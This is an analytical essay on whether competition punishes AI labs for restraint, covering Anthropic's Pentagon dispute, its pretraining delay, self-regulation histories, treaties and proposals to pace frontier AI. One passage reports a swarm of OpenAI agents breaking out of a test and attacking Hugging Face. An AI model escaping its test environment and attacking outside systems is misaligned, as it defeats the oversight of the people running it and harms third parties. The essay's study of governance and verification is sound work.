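Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the clearest case of a lab losing business through restraint. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. The department wanted it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

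Besides taking its money elsewhere, the department designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain under two separate laws on 3 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. MeriTalk reported that the label prevents the department's contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. President Trump also ordered a government-wide ban, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company.

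The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises court filings from that month in which Anthropic's executives estimated the damage. They said hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from work for the department was at risk. The finance chief thought the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that a lawyer for the company told a hearing that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, and that a financial services firm had paused negotiations.

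Anthropic presented these figures to convince a judge that it faced severe harm, so it had good reason to count the customers it lost but not any customers or recruits its stand had won. The appeals court judged the harm to be smaller in April, when it refused to suspend one of the designations and weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a conflict.

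The courts have since split over the case. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the wider bans. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

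Anthropic lost ground with a particular customer because of its restraint, so the case shows selection, though of unknown size. It kept its policy, and its sales came under pressure. But most of the feared loss, the "multiple billions", came from the government's power to frighten or forbid other customers, rather than from buyers who preferred a less restrained product. If the department had bought from someone else and done nothing more, Anthropic would have lost only the hundreds of millions tied to defence work.

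Part of the American government raised c for a careful lab rather than lowering it by fining careless ones, arguing that the lab's restraint weakened the country's military. Competition between blocs can therefore add to the pressure against restraint within them, although the August ruling shows that a government's own courts may oppose such moves.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to projects including alignment,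 and kept its existing models on sale.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement in which he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers of the post were suspicious, and one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick.

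Whatever the motive, the six-week delay, during which research at Anthropic continues, seems to do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

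Anthropic announced a second measure that might matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research further capabilities. Lifland's group estimates that applying this wait throughout the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

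The small estimates are more informative about b, the benefit to the world, than about c, what Anthropic gives up. They suggest that the world gets a few extra days to prepare from the delay itself, plus whatever Anthropic achieves with better security and alignment. Anthropic's loss could be larger or smaller. If its next product is waiting on pretraining, the company might sell an older model for six weeks while a rival sells a newer one. If other work would have delayed the product anyway, Anthropic may have lost almost nothing.

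The delay is evidence of transmission toward more restraint. It can't yet be evidence of selection, since the training run would only just have started and no customer has had to wait for anything. Nine months after loosening its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model because the model's alignment and security did not meet a standard the company had set for itself, which is close to what the old promise required. A researcher who scored restraint only from policy documents would therefore have recorded a fall in February and missed the rise in November.

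These swings also weaken the case that a lab inherits restraint from its own past. Within one year, the same company relaxed one commitment, gave up a large customer to keep another commitment, and then slowed itself down. Selection can still act on a trait that changes this often, but it has less time to do so before the trait changes again.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his latest statement of the argument, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He says the term means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

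His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, even if nobody pressures them.

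The argument contains two separate claims. One is that restraint attracts staff and customers, which would make c smaller. The other is that rivals copy the practice, which is transmission. Copying would remove Anthropic's recruiting advantage, but also the handicap of being the only careful lab, so the race to the top could succeed without making its leader any richer.

The mechanism is probably strongest in recruitment. A few labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology they are building, and a chief executive would quickly notice losing several of them to a rival. Unlike customers, researchers work in the field and can judge fairly well whether a safety practice is serious.

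Regulation may offer an even better example, because a practice that began as one company's voluntary policy in 2023 helped shape the law for its competitors. GovAI's analysis describes how frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

But the practices that spread were mostly the less burdensome ones. Writing a framework and reporting on risks takes some staff time, while a promise to stop training could mean losing the lead. Anthropic loosened its promise to stop training while it was expanding its safety documentation and reporting. That fits the earlier result that competition may preserve less burdensome measures and erode more burdensome ones, though one company's policy is only weak evidence for it.

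The effect of restraint on hiring also depends on how visible it is. Job candidates can cite a published policy or a refused contract when they turn a company down, but they are unlikely to know how thoroughly a rival tested its last model. Labs may therefore put more effort into practices that outsiders can see than into those that reduce risk most.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a lab which races in order to lead by example also draws others into racing. If the highest standard any lab reaches is still far too low, as he believes, the example isn't worth the extra racing. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much those practices matter to candidates.

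Amodei accepts part of the first objection, conceding that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. If that is right, Anthropic has not always gained as much from restraint as it gave up, and the race to the top offsets only part of the pressure.

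### What Anthropic's growth can show

Anthropic has a reputation for restraint and is doing well commercially, which we would not expect if restraint were badly punished. By March 2026 it had more than 300,000 business customers and had become a market leader in AI for programming. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a public share offering, that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It had raised $141 billion in all and still held $131 billion.

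Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and remained rich enough to keep competing at the frontier. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, that any lab that holds back quickly becomes irrelevant. Its executives' claim of billions in lost business doesn't contradict this, because a company can grow fast and still grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

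The growth is much weaker evidence that restraint helps a lab grow. Customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code. Suppose a better coding tool adds 20 points to a lab's annual growth and refusing certain contracts takes away 3. The lab would outgrow a rival that lacked the tool and accepted the contracts, and the selection term of the Price equation would be positive even though restraint had slowed the lab's growth.

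Restraint may also be a result of success rather than a cause of it. A company with $131 billion on hand can afford to start a training run six weeks late, while one that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its chips cannot. Labs that delay would then tend to be those already doing well, and a comparison of growth rates would make delay appear to help growth.

A third difficulty is that Anthropic's sales figures don't separate any rewards for restraint from the rewards for a better product. Business customers may pay more for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private, but selling such a model isn't a form of restraint.

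The Pentagon dispute doesn't settle whether restraint costs labs ground either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, a few months after the designation. The designation may have had a delayed effect on cautious customers, but a court victory in August should have reassured some of them. Growth that fast also rarely lasts, and Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

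In Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that it would slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Companies list almost every imaginable danger in such documents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that this one even mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning about rivals therefore doesn't prove that restraint would ruin Anthropic, but it is some evidence that fear of falling behind shapes its plans. Five weeks later the company announced a delay on its own, which suggests that it considered six weeks an acceptable exception.

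The record more strongly supports the claim that rivals' conduct influences how labs write their policies than the claim that restrained labs lose market share. Three of the four cases concern a lab's own choices. Only the Pentagon dispute shows restraint reducing a lab's business, and in that case a government did most of the punishing.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would follow many acts of restraint by several labs. For each act, researchers would record what the lab gave up and for how long, then track the lab's and its rivals' shares of customers, compute and senior staff over the next year. They would need to choose the acts before looking at the results, because a refusal that led to a lawsuit is easier to remember than one that drew no attention.

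Such a study needs enough cases to distinguish an effect of restraint from chance. If restraint made no difference, a lab would be about as likely to gain share afterwards as to lose it. In a sample of 20 independent cases, labs would have to lose share in at least 15 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. There are not yet 20 clear cases, and several from the same company in the same year would not be independent.

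Accidental delays could help show how much ground labs lose by waiting. When a lab trains six weeks late because a data centre opened late, its losses are a fairer guide to the effect of a delay than if it had chosen a convenient time to wait. If customers mostly wait through accidental delays, labs could probably delay deliberately more often without losing much ground, but if customers leave and don't come back, competition does punish at least this kind of restraint.

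The Pentagon dispute also allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the designation applied to companies with defence contracts and left others free to use Claude. Researchers with access to billing records could compare the two groups' spending on Claude before and after March, and again after the August ruling. If only the defence contractors spent less, the drop would measure the designation's direct effect. If other companies also cut back, researchers would need to find out whether those companies feared the government or disliked Anthropic's limits.

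To test whether there is a race to the top, researchers would need candidates' reasons for accepting and refusing jobs, collected anonymously by someone other than the employer. Anthropic asks its recruits to credit its responsible practices when they tell rivals why they joined, so those statements are a poor measure of their actual reasons. Researchers would also need to check whether a smaller share of candidates accept a lab's offers after it weakens a safeguard, and whether the lab then restores the safeguard.

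Customers are easier to study in an experiment. The race experiment could add a third group of players who buy from the two companies and can see which has been safe. In one version a setback would harm the buyers, and in another it would harm strangers. If buyers rewarded safety only in the first version, that would suggest the market will protect a lab's customers but not the public.

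## Whether rules above the lab or nation change what competition rewards

The two-bloc example suggests four things to check about any rule that is meant to protect restraint:

- whether it lowers the private cost of restraint, c, for instance by fining members that skip it
- whether it makes members alike, so that unrestrained members can't outgrow restrained ones
- whether the benefit stays inside the group that follows the rule
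- what happens to outsiders, who might enjoy the benefit without following the rule

The record of AI governance is still too short to settle these questions. Labs made their voluntary commitments in Seoul only in 2024. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. In September, six companies signed a White House accord, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline. Amodei's proposed legislation is still an outline. It is too early to judge any of the 2026 measures by its results, so this section relies more on older cases from other fields.

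### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every American company that owned a reactor, because public support fell and regulators imposed new demands on all of them. By December the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. In his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees traces its influence to the companies' shared vulnerability, since another accident at any plant might have ended the whole industry.

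INPO sends a team of about 20 specialists, some on loan from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but its president reveals them to a meeting of the chief executives once a year, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less to insure plants with good grades.

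Peer pressure had limits. INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. Rees thinks INPO was so effective partly because everyone knew the regulator backed it.

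The average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and about once a year by the mid-1990s. Regulators also tightened their rules over the same period, so we can't tell how much of this improvement INPO caused.

INPO does well on all four questions, but it worked under favorable conditions. Most of its members were regional monopolies that could not take each other's customers, and their regulators often let them pass safety spending on to households. A plant that rarely shuts down also sells more electricity, so much of what INPO wanted paid for itself and was not strictly restraint. Outsiders were not a problem either, because nobody could run an American reactor without joining.

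About half of the country's reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that competed to sell power on open markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and by some measures it improved. This is good evidence that competition does not have to reduce safety in an industry that already has inspectors, penalties and a shared fear of the next accident.

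AI labs may be developing a similar fear. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But a lab's failures are harder to count than a reactor's shutdowns. Labs also compete for the same customers, so each has more reason to hide what it has learned.

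### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. They agreed to ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. However, the companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

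King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared plants by the toxic emissions they had to report to the government, weighted by how harmful each chemical was and adjusted for the plant's size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be in the programme, and after it began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

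Later studies found more mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that the programme raised its members' toxic emissions by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Their companion study found that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of more than two thirds.

Both results could be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while people who live downwind bear most of the harm from emissions. A programme without sanctions may help companies do what already serves their interests, and do little for anyone else. If AI labs behave the same way, self-regulation would probably do more to stop agents from damaging a lab's own systems than to protect people outside the lab from a model it sells.

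Sanctions also seem to affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared the programmes of four trade associations. Responsible Care attracted the worse polluters, but the forest products association's programme, which did expel members for breaking its rules, did not.

### A treaty with penalties for outsiders

In the 1970s, chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the whole planet from ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries agreed to limit CFCs by signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They cooperated even though the population structure problem should apply fully here, since there is no competition between planets to reward good management of an ozone layer. Countries have phased out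 about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to gain from cutting them even if no other country did. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, reports the American government's estimates from the time. Acting alone, the country would spend about $21 billion and gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. If other countries joined, the gain would rise to almost $3.6 trillion. Even alone, then, the United States would get back about 65 times what it spent, while a bloc that restrained itself alone in the two-bloc example got back only one and a half times what it gave up.

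Production could still move to countries outside the treaty, so members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them. A country that met the limits without joining could keep trading, so the penalty depended on conduct. Once most countries with large markets had joined, staying out meant losing those markets. From 1990, a fund paid the extra costs of poorer countries, which also had ten more years to comply. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions in particular made countries want to join a treaty they might otherwise have abandoned.

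The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A second team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years. Scientists could detect the violation without entering a factory because CFCs escape into air that anyone can sample.

The phase-out of CFCs gives some reason to hope that trade penalties could work for AI, but the American chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. Labs and governments have no comparable substitute for frontier AI. A government that fears losing a war also has a military reason to stay ahead in AI, which no country had with refrigerators.

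### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but they created no inspectorate to check. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme in the years around the signing, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

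In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Americans suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. According to former participants, many Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet violation and corrected that belief.

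Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system and gave up in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real violators and expose the secrets of honest companies. Both objections will arise for AI, because data centres look much the same whether they train dangerous models or harmless ones, and an inspector who can examine a model might be able to steal it.

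Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have kept their promise, but this is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, because a government that expects to lose little through restraint doesn't need much enforcement. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons.

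The answers in the table are inferences from these histories.

| | Lower cost of restraint? | Members alike? | Benefit stays inside? | Outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, through insurance, peer pressure and a regulator | Largely | Mostly | None could operate |
| Responsible Care | Very little | No, companies assessed themselves | Only partly, since the whole industry shares a reputation | Shared the reputation |
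| Montreal Protocol | Yes, through a fund for poorer countries | Largely, after a transition | No | Lost trade |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Only on paper | No | No penalty |

The Montreal Protocol is the most informative of the four for AI, because it succeeded even though its main benefit went to the whole world. Apparently a group can sustain restraint that also benefits outsiders if it can deny them something else, such as trade. Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and all of them differ from AI in many ways. But both failures lacked independent inspection and credible penalties, and a promising AI measure should at least have a plan for each.

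### What labs promised in Seoul and Washington

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to specify in it which risks the company would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the level it considered intolerable.

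By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, though xAI's was a draft. The frameworks varied widely in quality. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

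The Seoul commitments therefore look more like Responsible Care than INPO. They probably made labs' written policies more alike, and may have made publishing a framework easier by making it normal. They did not help a lab that stopped a model while its rivals continued. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, and no other signatory could penalise it.

A second set of promises followed on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as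 voluntary.

Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Outside evaluators would improve on the Seoul commitments because they could report what a lab had failed to do. But without a penalty, a lab that ignored them would risk only embarrassment. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, also used embarrassment, but it had the backing of an insurer and of a regulator that could close a plant.

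### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, with penalties for breaching them. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this level of risk when a model is trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and restrict it or remove it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

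The fine alone may be too small to reverse the competitive pressure against restraint. For a lab with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If that reduced the lab's growth by 0.03, it would offset less than a sixth of the 0.2 that an unrestrained lab gains in the two-bloc example, even if the Commission caught every violation. Exclusion from a market of about 450 million people would be a much stronger penalty.

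The Act also deals with outsiders better than most national rules do. It covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, including American and Chinese labs. But a lab can avoid the Act by not offering its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If several labs did that, Europeans would lose products while the worldwide race continued.

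The Act may also apply too late to some models, because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Many of the dangers that worry labs in 2026 come from models they use internally, including those that help build the next generation. The Commission has had its powers for four months, so nobody can yet say whether they have changed how labs compete.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

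In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace frontier AI development. They asked for American support for an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown.

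The statement is strong evidence that people inside the labs believe c is large, but weaker evidence that they are right, and they gave up little by signing it. It may still have had a practical effect. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, where each lab would hold back if it expected the others to, this knowledge can change what labs do.

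Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

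Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let labs take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. In the example's terms, he expects a common rule to bring c close to zero among the labs it binds. That is plausible for domestic rivals, since they would all wait together. It is much less certain that the American lead would survive, because that would depend on what Chinese labs did in the meantime.

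Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the direction. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators and that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Rivals that agree to slow their products can look like a cartel under antitrust law, so Amodei wanted government support for the more ambitious kinds of coordination.

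Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the labs' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't exploit it. If assurance would be enough to make them slow down, the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and evaluators who can vouch for each lab might solve much of the problem without penalties. Martin also points to investors, whom neither evaluators nor rivals control. AI shares fell in the week of the announcements, and investors may punish a slower industry even if every lab slows equally.

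On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself waits only 14 days. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

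The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up. If that is right, it roughly shows how much restraint one lab thinks it can manage alone and how much it would accept if its rivals had to match it. But Anthropic may simply have started with a short trial, and Amodei said the wait might grow.

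How the government paces frontier AI development could matter as much as whether it does. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei had considered limiting the compute that labs spend on improving capabilities, but now prefers blocking any model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. A compute limit slows careful and careless labs alike. With a capability threshold, a lab that has done its safety work can proceed while a careless one has to wait, so safety work helps a lab grow. That would reverse the sign of c, provided the agency can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

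Parekh compares this power to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model before it existed. This power is the part of the plan most likely to change what competition rewards, and it also gives officials the most room for error or abuse.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) also report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no role for government and no enforcement. Like the Seoul agreement, it would be unenforced, though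 it promises more.

### Objections from the White House and from critics of the labs

The Trump administration opposes the plan, partly because it fears losing the race with China. Sacks calls Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that build many small custom models cannot.

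Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The start-up would be at a disadvantage however careful it was, so the rule would select for size instead of restraint. A threshold that exempts everything well below the frontier would avoid most of this harm. Amodei's plan concerns frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train, so this objection seems weaker against it than against a rule for all AI. VandeHei and Allen mention the opposite worry, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

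Other critics suspect regulatory capture but want stricter rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

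Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf's best point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is his reply that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The histories of INPO and Responsible Care support him. Evaluators inside a lab can establish what happened, but someone else has to penalize carelessness. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection, since it would let the government block a training run.

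A rule can be worth adopting even if a company stands to gain from it. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the ozone layer still benefited. The test is whether the rule would also constrain the company that proposed it. A law that stopped Anthropic from training a model would pass, while one that only required long reports might not.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Parekh points out that any bill still needs the president's signature. Until a proposal becomes law, it can affect competition only through what labs expect.

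### What the United States and China have agreed

A binding American law would not end the race between blocs. The United States and China took a small step toward cooperation in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits neither side to any limits.

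As of mid-November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how this would work.

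A hotline changes none of the payoffs in the two-bloc example. It could still prevent a disaster, for instance if one government warned the other that a runaway program was not an attack. It may also build the trust that a later agreement would need. But as a limit on the race, it is more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol, because it provides for neither inspections nor penalties.

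Amodei has ranked further agreements by how feasible he thinks they are. According to ABC News, the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

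The missile treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A 60-day wait would be even harder to check, because it concerns which model a lab's own researchers use and for what. Evaluators inside the lab could probably tell, but it is hard to imagine either country admitting the other's evaluators to its leading labs.

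Technical methods may eventually help verify compliance. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six partly independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. If several were combined, a cheat would have to defeat all of them. For example, if three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. But much of the technology still needs development, and both governments would have to trust that it didn't contain a hidden way to spy on them.

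Penalties are a problem too. Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation. The controls may preserve a lead that American labs could partly give up to work on safety. But unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, which countries could avoid by complying, the controls would stay in place even if China showed restraint. While that remains true, they slow China down without giving it a reason to join an agreement. Offering to relax some of them in return for verified limits would give it a reason, but could strengthen China's labs if verification failed.

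### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models would be hard to control even with a treaty between governments, because anyone can download, run and modify them. Users can remove the safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. When a lab in a restrained bloc withholds a dangerous ability, the protection lasts only until an open model elsewhere has it.

That interval may be short, because open models have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within about a year, and sometimes within months. But labs also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the frontier than comparisons with released closed models suggest.

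A lead of a few months can still be useful. If a closed model can find thousands of flaws in widely used software, its developer can give software companies early access so they can fix many of the flaws before an open model finds them. The extra time helps much less against a threat that has no quick fix, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

The gap also limits how long a bloc can hold back without losing customers. Suppose the best open models were six months behind, all American labs delayed their releases by 90 days, and Chinese developers of open models kept their pace. The American labs would lose about half their lead, and some customers would switch to the open models, which are often cheaper. The loss might be smaller, because developers of open models learn from the closed ones and might slow down too. Amodei's waiting period would not have this effect directly, since a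 lab could sell its new model while waiting to use it for research.

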